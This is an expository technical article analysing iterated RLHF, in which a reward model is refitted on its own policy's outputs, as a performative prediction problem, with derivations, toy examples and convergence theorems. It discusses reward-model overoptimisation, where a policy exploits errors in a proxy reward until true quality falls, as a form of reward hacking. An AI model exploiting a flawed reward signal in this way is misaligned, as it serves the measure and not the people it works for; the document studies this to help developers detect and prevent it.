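# Retraining a reward model on the outputs of the policy it trains, analysed as performative prediction

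## How a reward model comes to choose its own training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on human judgements of its output. People compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model that predicts those comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, and is treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

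Developers often train the reward model and the policy more than once. They sample new responses from the trained policy, collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and train the policy again. From the second round on, people judge responses from a policy that the previous reward model helped train, so each reward model partly determines the next one's training data. The theory of performative prediction covers models with this property. It grew out of forecasts about people, such as traffic and credit forecasts.

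### One round of RLHF

A round starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. For a prompt $x$ it produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a person picks the better one. The usual assumption about that choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

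Here $r$ is the true reward, a number assumed to underlie the person's choices. If two responses have equal reward, the person is equally likely to choose either. If the rewards differ by 1, the person chooses the better response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%.

Nobody observes $r$. Developers therefore fit a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by maximum likelihood. Writing $y_w$ for the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ for the loser, they minimise

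$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that it does not change the policy that results from optimising the scores either.

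Next comes the policy. Developers look for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference in pursuit of reward.

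This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ back in: the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are equal. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score. Real training only gets near this. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible text, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm instead, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

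### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a plain answer and the same answer with an apology in front. The reference policy gives the plain answer 90% of the time. People also prefer the plain answer, whose true reward is 1 higher, but the reward model mistakenly scores the apologetic answer 1 higher. This example is invented, but *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores.

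The closed form multiplies the odds of the apologetic answer, which start at 1 to 9, by $e^{1/\beta}$. The last column below gives the expected number of pairs, out of 1,000 that a developer samples from the policy, in which the two answers differ. In the next round, only those pairs carry information about which answer people like better.

| Policy | Apologetic answers | Informative pairs per 1,000 |
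|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 180 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 356 |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 495 |
| β = 0.2 | 94% | 108 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.96% | about 0.8 |

At β = 0.5, the mistake does some damage, but the new data can correct it. They include 495 informative comparisons, about 360 of which should favour the plain answer, and refitting on them reverses the sign. At β = 0.1, the same mistake removes nearly all the evidence against it, so the developer pays for 1,000 comparisons and expects fewer than one that could expose the error. A reward model "chooses" its data in the sense that its errors affect which comparisons are collected, and this toy case shows that the effect can either expose an error or hide it.

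### Why a fixed reward model invites overoptimisation

In a single round, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens in this setting in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

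The proxy score kept climbing. The gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. Training beyond that peak is overoptimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - b\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $b$ are fitted coefficients ($b$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/b-1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and therefore a later and higher peak. More comparisons helped as well, although below roughly 2,000 of them the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty helped less than one might hope: it stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, much as ending the run early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their hyperparameters.

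Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is better, and the policy then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. Simple noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise but still raises the true reward on average.

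High accuracy on the reference policy's responses gives little protection here. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A misspecified reward ranks the first two correctly but puts the rare, worst response on top. This reward still correctly orders about 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, yet hard optimisation moves the policy onto the worst response. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, the reward model needs to be reliable in the region where optimisation will end up.

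The pattern from the 2022 experiments, which used GPT-3-era models, has held in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are used in place of the gold reward. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

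The 2022 paper left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The $\log M$ part arises because the data give no reason to rate a response above or below average unless it appears in a comparison. The best a policy can do is therefore to find the top response among the $2M$ or fewer that did appear, and the expected maximum of $N$ normally distributed rewards grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance in peak gold reward. Plain $\log M$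 fitted about as well for their smallest reward models, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. By the formula alone, 500 times as much data multiplies the attainable gain by about 1.4.

But the proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. That holds in the first round, but in the second the pairs come from a policy that has already been trained on reward information. Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work.

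### The loop, step by step

If the trouble is that the policy leaves the region where the reward model has data, an obvious response is to collect data where the policy now is. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the iterated version to work by Bai and colleagues in 2022, who used it because their reward model had too little data among high-scoring responses. Their general form of the algorithm starts from $\pi_0 = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and repeats the following for rounds $k = 1, 2, \dots$

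1. Sample two responses to each prompt from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Collect a preference for each pair, from people or from a gold reward model.
3. Assemble a training set from the new comparisons and, possibly, the old ones.
4. Fit a reward model to that set, starting from the same initial checkpoint every time.
5. Form the reward to optimise from the new reward model and, possibly, earlier ones.
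6. Pick a starting point for the policy.
7. Train the policy against the reward to get $\pi_k$.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 can be done in different ways. For the training data, a developer can keep only the newest comparisons, pool the comparisons from all rounds, or draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Pooling takes more compute each round because the training set keeps growing. It also keeps evidence that the current policy no longer generates. In the two-response case at β = 0.1, the 180 informative pairs from the first round are almost the only data that could still correct the apology error.

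The reward in step 5 can be the latest model's score, the mean score across all the models so far, or the lowest score from any of them. Using the mean or the minimum requires running $k$ reward models throughout policy training. Averaging the models' weights produces a single model, so only one has to be run.

The cautious option is to restart the policy from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ each round, which discards the previous optimisation. Continuing from $\pi_{k-1}$ keeps that optimisation, but also keeps any bad behaviour the policy has learned. It also weakens the KL penalty if the penalty measures distance from the round's own starting point, because the policy can then drift a little further from the original every round while being penalised only for that round's drift. A third option is to interpolate between the weights of the last starting point and those of the last trained policy.

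How much should all this help? Gao and colleagues made a rough prediction from their curve. Split a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of length $d/k$, refit the reward model before each, and add up the gains:

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

Refitting therefore adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold reward. This softens the decline but doesn't reduce the loss to ordinary noise, which is included in $\alpha$. In the formula, the added term grows without limit as $k$ increases, and Gao and colleagues say that this can't hold beyond some number of rounds. The calculation also assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $\alpha$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. The second assumption looks doubtful for the loop, because both coefficients depend on the reward model's data, and from round two onwards those data depend on the previous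 reward model.

### A forecast that changes the traffic

Performative prediction studies this dependence. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict, with traffic as one example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation service forecasts that a small side road will be the fastest way out, many drivers take it, and the road jams.

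In an example with invented numbers, a forecast of $f$ minutes for the side road leads to a drive of $30 - f/2$ minutes, because a longer forecast deters drivers. The service starts with a forecast of 10 and each evening publishes the time it measured the evening before. Its forecasts run 10, 25, 17.5, 21.25, 19.4 and converge to 20, a forecast that comes true when published. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the drive takes $40 - f$ minutes, a forecast of 20 would still come true, but the service never reaches it. Its forecasts alternate between 10 and 30 indefinitely.

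*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast necessarily invalidates it, and how Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. They showed that a self-consistent forecast, one that comes true after publication, exists if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But its existence does not guarantee that repeated updating will reach it, as the second set of drivers shows.

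Coming true is also a weak test of a prediction's quality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare models that have settled in this way to echo chambers, because the data always agree with the model even though a better one may exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples of predictions that perfectly match the outcomes they cause but explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

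In RLHF, the reward model corresponds to the forecast and policy training to the drivers' reaction. The analogy is imperfect because training pushes the policy directly towards high scores, while drivers react to the forecast without caring whether it is right. Wolf and colleagues therefore liken the loop to strategic classification, the branch of the theory in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier, as a loan applicant might.

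### Does refitting settle, and on something good?

The traffic example raises those two questions for RLHF. A reward model could stop changing from round to round because it has become accurate, or because the policy no longer produces outputs that would reveal its errors.

Proofs can give exact answers to both questions, but only for loops that satisfy their assumptions. Wolf and colleagues doubt that RLHF satisfies an important one, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the trained policy. In simulations with a gold reward model, researchers can measure the true reward at every step and rerun the loop with one choice changed. However, the gold reward model is a neural network standing in for human annotators, and the scale is small. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds on a policy with 410 million parameters. Production reports cover real annotators and far larger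 models, but a developer who refits a reward model will often change the prompts and the training recipe in the same round. Without a parallel run using the old reward model, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the refit.

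## The loop written as a performative prediction problem

The proofs in performative prediction apply to RLHF only if each object in them has a counterpart in the loop. The object that describes how the data depend on the deployed model needs the most care.

### Stable points and performative optima

In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, the distribution map, for the distribution of data that arises once a model with parameters $\phi$ is in use. Any model $\phi'$, deployed or not, then has an expected loss on those data:

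$$\mathrm{Risk}(\phi', \mathcal{D}(\phi)) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(\phi'; z)\big]$$

where $\ell(\phi'; z)$ is the loss of $\phi'$ on a single data point $z$. A model's performative risk is its loss on the data that it induces itself, $\mathrm{PR}(\phi) = \mathrm{Risk}(\phi, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$.

A stable point $\phi_{PS}$ and a performative optimum $\phi_{PO}$ satisfy

$$\phi_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\phi, \mathcal{D}(\phi_{PS})), \qquad \phi_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathrm{Risk}(\phi, \mathcal{D}(\phi))$$

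We test for stability by searching over models with the data held fixed, but to find the optimum we have to let the data change with each candidate model.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows how the stable and optimal points differ. A coin has a visible feature $x$, either $+1$ or $-1$. A model with parameter $\theta$ predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and publishing the prediction changes the true probability to $\tfrac12 + (0.2 + 0.2\theta)x$. The stable point satisfies $\theta = 0.2 + 0.2\theta$, so $\theta = 0.25$, and the predicted probability equals the true one. But the expected squared error is $0.25 - 0.4\theta + 0.6\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1/3$. The coin's actual slope there is only about 0.27, so refitting the optimal model to the data it produces would move $\theta$ away from the optimum. The optimal model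 overstates the slope because doing so makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. This suggests that low performative risk may be a poor goal for a reward model.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe testing for it by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and checking whether the refitted model does any better on that data. No such test exists for the optimum, because data from one deployment don't generally show how a different model would do after its own deployment.

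### The reward model as the deployed model

Wolf and colleagues translate performative prediction into RLHF terms in an appendix. The parameters $\phi$ are those of the reward model, and deploying a reward model means training a policy against it. The distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is then over prompts paired with responses from the policy optimised for $r_\phi$. Refitting the reward model to comparisons of those responses is one step of repeated retraining.

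They define $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ over single responses, while the Bradley-Terry loss needs a pair and a verdict, so it helps to write out a whole comparison. Let $\pi_\phi$ be the policy trained against $r_\phi$. The probability of drawing prompt $x$, then responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and then seeing a person prefer $y_1$ is

$$P(x)\;\pi_\phi(y_1\mid x)\;\pi_\phi(y_2\mid x)\;P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

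A reward model is stable if a full round of the loop leaves it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues infer that such a reward model would not be overoptimised, which seems too strong in general. Stability only means that no other reward model in the same class fits the comparisons from that round better. If the class is too narrow, the best fit can still rank common responses wrongly, and even a flexible reward model can be badly wrong about responses that the policy never gives.

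### The policy as the deployed model

One can also cast the policy as the deployed model and let the reward model be the thing that reacts. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the problem this way. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, they look for

$$\max_\theta\ \mathcal{J}(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi)$$

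Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the KL-penalised score from the reward model, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the reward model's loss on responses from policy $\pi_\theta$. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) commits to a move and a follower (the reward model) then makes its best reply. Gauthier and colleagues justify this formulation for pipelines that train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates. They also assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees exactly one best reply.

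This version belongs to performative reinforcement learning, a framework that *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits to Mandal and colleagues. In this framework, both the reward function and the rules by which the environment moves from one state to the next depend on the deployed policy. RLHF is a simple case in which only the reward changes, because appending a token to a text works the same way whichever policy is in use.

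| | Reward model deployed | Policy deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | reward model $r_\phi$ | policy $\pi_\theta$ |
| Loss | Bradley-Terry loss | minus the KL-penalised score |
| Data | comparisons of the policy's responses | the policy's responses, scored by the refitted reward model |
| Response | developer trains a policy against $r_\phi$ | developer refits the reward model to comparisons |
| Stable point | refitting returns the same reward model | retraining returns the same policy |
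| Optimum | lowest prediction loss on the comparisons it induces | highest score from the reward model it induces |

If both training steps have unique solutions, the two versions have the same stable points. At a stable point, the policy is optimal for the reward model, and the reward model is the best fit to comparisons of the policy's outputs. The two versions have different optima because the objective in one is to predict labels and in the other is to earn a high score. Neither definition includes the true reward.

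Treating the reward model as deployed makes it simpler to study whether refitting settles, because Perdomo and colleagues analyse repeated refitting of the deployed model. Treating the policy as deployed is more useful for working out how policy training could take the next reward model into account.

### Only the choice of responses changes

In the probability of a comparison above, $\phi$ affects how often each response turns up but not the last factor, $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, because the setup assumes that a person judges a given pair the same way whichever policy wrote it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses the same assumption to simplify the ratio of a comparison's probabilities under two policies. The preference term cancels, leaving only the ratio of the response probabilities. Statisticians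 use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not.

In RLHF, the loop does not change the true reward of a response, at least while the assumption about human judgement holds. The traffic forecast, by contrast, changed the quantity it was forecasting. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another such case, in which US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them, so the prediction changes those students' outcomes.

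The consequences follow from the Bradley-Terry loss. For one pair, let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $y_1$ and $q$ the probability that a reward model $\phi'$ predicts. The expected loss on that pair is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the label is. Averaging over the pairs that the policy produces gives

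$$\mathrm{Risk}(\phi', \mathcal{D}(\phi)) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\phi}\big[H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The choice of $\phi'$ affects only the KL part, which is never negative. Suppose the reward model is well-specified, meaning that some setting $\phi^*$ reproduces the true reward. Then $q = p$ on every pair, so the KL part is zero whichever policy supplied the responses. So $\phi^*$ minimises the loss on every $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, including its own, $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$, which makes it a stable point. This holds for any sensitivity, meaning how far $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ moves per unit change in $\phi$.

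If we also assume that every response keeps a positive probability, any reward model that gets some pair wrong has a higher expected loss than the true reward on every $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, because that pair appears with positive probability. The true reward is therefore the only stable point, up to a constant added to all scores for a prompt. With unlimited data, a single refit from any starting point reaches it, so no convergence theorem is needed.

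So with unlimited data, performativity can only cause problems if the reward model is misspecified or some responses drop out of the sample. With finite data, sampling error matters too. The result also holds in the game of Gauthier and colleagues if their reward model has no regularisation penalty. When $\phi^*(\theta)$ is the true reward for every policy, the policy does not influence its next reward model. This fits their experiments with small neural networks, in which the loop was particularly likely to fail when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward.

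### What misspecification brings back

In an invented example, a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. The medium answer has true reward 1 and the others have 0. The reference policy gives the short, medium and long answers with probabilities 50%, 40% and 10%. The reward model can only score length. It has one parameter, $w$, and gives the short answer $w$, the medium answer $2w$ and the long answer $3w$, so no value of $w$ ranks the medium answer above both others. In each round, the developer refits $w$ to unlimited comparisons from the latest policy, then trains a new policy from the reference to the exact optimum.

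| Round | Fitted w, β = 1 | Fitted w, β = 0.1 | Most common answer, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | long (88%) |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.85 | short (99.98%) |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | long (99.98%) |
| 4 | 0.24 | −1.00 | short (over 99.99%) |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | long (99.98%) |

The reference policy's comparisons are mostly short against medium, where the longer answer usually wins, so the first fit rewards length. Under hard optimisation (β = 0.1), the policy then moves to the long answer. The informative comparisons are now mostly long against medium, where the shorter answer wins, so the next fit penalises length. After that, the reward model alternates between two settings. Each fits its own training data almost perfectly, but the policy almost never gives the medium answer. A stable value exists at about $w = 0.065$, but refits move away from it.

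With β = 1 the loop settles near $w = 0.24$, where the reward model still scores the long answer above the medium one. Its policy gives the medium answer 43% of the time, compared with 64% for a policy trained on the true reward with the same β. The reward model would pass the refitting test for stability described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. But a developer who looked at individual pairs would notice an error, since the model predicts that the long answer beats the medium one 56% of the time and people choose it 27% of the time.

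If the reward model could score each answer separately, the first fit would be right and later refits would not change it, at either value of β.

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the reward function behind human choices generally lies outside the reward model's class, and they interpret overoptimisation as covariate shift under this misspecification. A misspecified model fitted by maximum likelihood ends up closest to the truth on the training distribution and can be far from the best model elsewhere, a result that *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces to Shimodaira (2000). In the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labels the data for reward models with 70 or 160 million, so those reward models probably cannot match it exactly.

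If people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, no reward function reproduces them, so making the reward model larger doesn't help.

### Missing responses and limited data

The assumption that every response keeps a positive probability holds for the policy itself, since a language model's output layer gives every token a probability above zero. Both Ackermann and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues rely on this. But the comparisons depend on how the developer samples from the policy. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 90% of the probability at each step, and capped responses at 256 new tokens. Under settings like these, many responses that the policy could produce have probability exactly zero in the training data.

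In the extreme case where a policy always gives the same answer, both responses in each pair are identical, so every reward model gives each response a probability of one half and all reward models have the same loss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the milder claim that errors in the reward model become hard to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) construct an analogous case with people. Whether a group of users takes part depends on how well the model serves it, and as developers refit the model to the users who remain, the loop can converge to a stable state in which a whole group has left.

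Long before probabilities reach zero, rare responses become expensive. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) gives a rate. For a large set of well-specified problems, fitting by ordinary maximum likelihood on $n$ data points from a source distribution finds the best predictor for a target distribution, with an error that shrinks like

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n}$$

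Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information one data point from the source or the target provides about the parameters. The error is large if the source data provide little information about parameters that matter on the target.

In the earlier apology example, hard optimisation at β = 0.1 left almost no informative pairs, so a developer would need roughly 220,000 comparisons from the trained policy to estimate the reward difference as precisely as 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy would. The true reward is the only stable point in that example too, but reaching it takes an impractical amount of data.

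### A loop with memory

Writing $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ assumes that the reward model alone determines the data. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly require that deploying the same model at two different times induce the same distribution. RLHF meets this requirement only if the developer restarts the policy from the same reference every round, trains it against the latest reward model alone, and refits the reward model on the newest comparisons alone. Two developers with the same reward model but different numbers of PPO steps get different policies, so $\mathcal{D}$ depends on the whole training recipe. Even within one recipe, runs with some random seeds overoptimised much more strongly than others in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues.

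Suppose instead that the developer continues from the previous policy and measures the KL penalty from there. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the closed form compounds:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_{\phi_j}(x,y)\Big)$$

The data now depend on every reward model deployed so far. In the apology example at β = 1, deploying the same faulty reward model three times raises the share of apologetic answers from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%.

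*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to cases like this. It replaces the distribution map with a transition map, $d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1}; \phi_t)$, so the new distribution depends on the old one as well as on the model. A stable point becomes a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged and the model is the best fit to that distribution.

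Memory can stop a loop from settling. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the model is a single number, and refitting sets it equal to the latest outcome. Without memory, the next outcome is 1 plus 0.6 times the model. Starting from 1, the outcomes are 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 and so on, approaching 2.5. If the next outcome also includes 0.6 times the previous outcome, they are 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2021) noted in a talk on this work that no stable pair exists at that strength.

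Different versions of the RLHF loop have different kinds of memory. Pooling comparisons from all rounds is fairly benign. After $k$ rounds of equal size, the newest data make up $1/k$ of the training set. This resembles a case that Brown and colleagues analyse, where each new distribution mixes a fixed share of fresh data with the old. If the developer kept deploying the same reward model, the mixture would approach that model's own $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$.

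Continuing the policy is worse behaved. Brown and colleagues require the transition map to be contractive, meaning that repeatedly deploying one model brings any two starting distributions closer together until both reach the same limit. The compounding update doesn't meet this condition, because a policy that always gives one answer stays the same under any reward model. Each such policy is therefore a separate limit, and which one is reached depends on the starting point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a looser setup, in which the distribution can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had lower loss on the distributions that the sequence induced.

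The argument about well-specified reward models still holds. The true reward minimises the loss on any mixture of comparisons from any sequence of policies, because people judge a given pair the same way throughout. Memory does change which responses remain in the data, and a developer who repeatedly continues training from the last policy but discards the old comparisons can lose most of those responses.

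## When repeated refitting converges

With unlimited data, a well-specified reward model needs only one refit. A convergence theorem is useful when the reward model is misspecified, or when a regularisation penalty keeps it from matching the true reward exactly. Perdomo and colleagues proved the standard theorem for the case where a developer refits the model each round on unlimited data induced by the previous model.

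### The theorem and its proof

Write $G(\phi)$ for the model that results from refitting to $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$. The theorem has three conditions.

- The loss is $m$-strongly convex in the parameters. For every data point, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{m}{2}\|\phi\|^2$.
- The loss is $L$-smooth. Its gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit change in the parameters or in the data point.
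- The distribution map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\phi), \mathcal{D}(\phi')) \le \varepsilon\|\phi-\phi'\|$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Under these conditions,

$$\|G(\phi) - G(\phi')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{m}\,\|\phi-\phi'\|$$

If $\varepsilon < m/L$, each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a fixed factor below 1. There is then exactly one stable point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. If the factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to the stable point at least a thousandfold.

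The traffic forecasts described earlier behave this way. Squared error has $m = L$, and the first set of drivers had a sensitivity of 0.5, so the distance to the stable forecast of 20 halved each evening. The second set had a sensitivity of 1, so the distance never shrank.

For the proof, let $a = G(\phi)$ and $b = G(\phi')$, and let $f$ and $f'$ be the expected losses on $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ and $\mathcal{D}(\phi')$.

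1. Since $a$ minimises $f$, strong convexity makes the slope of $f$ at $b$ steep: $(b-a)\cdot\nabla f(b) \ge m\|b-a\|^2$.
2. Since $b$ minimises $f'$, moving from $b$ towards $a$ cannot lower $f'$ at first: $(b-a)\cdot\nabla f'(b) \le 0$.
3. Subtracting gives $(b-a)\cdot\big(\nabla f(b)-\nabla f'(b)\big) \ge m\|b-a\|^2$.
4. The left side compares the average of one function, $(b-a)\cdot\nabla\ell(b;z)$, on two distributions. By smoothness, this function changes by at most $L\|b-a\|$ per unit change in $z$. Its average therefore changes by at most $L\|b-a\|$ times the earth mover's distance, which is at most $L\|b-a\|\cdot\varepsilon\|\phi-\phi'\|$.
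5. Combining steps 3 and 4 and dividing by $m\|b-a\|$ gives the result.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem. If a map shrinks all distances by a fixed factor, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly gives a sequence that converges to that point.

### What fails without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge at any positive sensitivity. Their example uses the linear loss $L y\phi$, with $\phi$ between −1 and 1 and an outcome $y = \varepsilon\phi$. The best fit is the endpoint with the opposite sign to $y$, so a loop that starts anywhere except zero jumps to an endpoint and then alternates between 1 and −1. A loss with a kink, which violates smoothness, can also oscillate at any sensitivity.

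Repeated refitting can fail to converge even when the limit on $\varepsilon$ is the only condition violated. For example, with squared error and an outcome of $1 + \varepsilon\phi$, no stable point exists at $\varepsilon = 1$. When $\varepsilon > 1$, a stable point exists, but each refit moves the model further away from it.

A map with jumps may have no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever $\phi$ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Under squared error, the refitted model then alternates between 0 and 1. RLHF without a KL penalty has jumps like this, because the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, and a tiny change in the reward model can change which response that is.

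The Bradley-Terry loss isn't strongly convex on its own. Its curvature in the score gap $t$ between two responses is $\sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$, which is 0.25 at a gap of zero and below 0.007 at a gap of 5. If the scores are linear in $\phi$, adding a penalty of $\tfrac{m}{2}\|\phi\|^2$ makes the loss strongly convex. In a neural network, the loss is generally not convex in the parameters, and a small penalty won't make it convex.

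A loop can still converge when the conditions fail. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model while applicants adjust their features in response. In one variant, the bank takes a single gradient step per round instead of refitting fully. This variant converged at low sensitivities, although none of the sensitivities they tried met the condition in their theorem for single-step updates.

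### How far stable points lie from optima

If the loss also changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data point, Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point and every performative optimum satisfy

$$\|\phi_{PO}-\phi_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\,\varepsilon}{m}$$

Let $d$ be the distance between the stable point and the performative optimum. On the stable point's data, strong convexity makes the optimum's loss at least $\tfrac{m}{2}d^2$ higher than the stable point's. But the optimum has the lowest performative risk, so its loss on its own data is no higher than the stable point's loss on the stable point's data. Evaluating the optimum on the stable point's data instead of its own raises its loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$. So $\tfrac{m}{2}d^2 \le L_z\varepsilon d$, which gives the bound.

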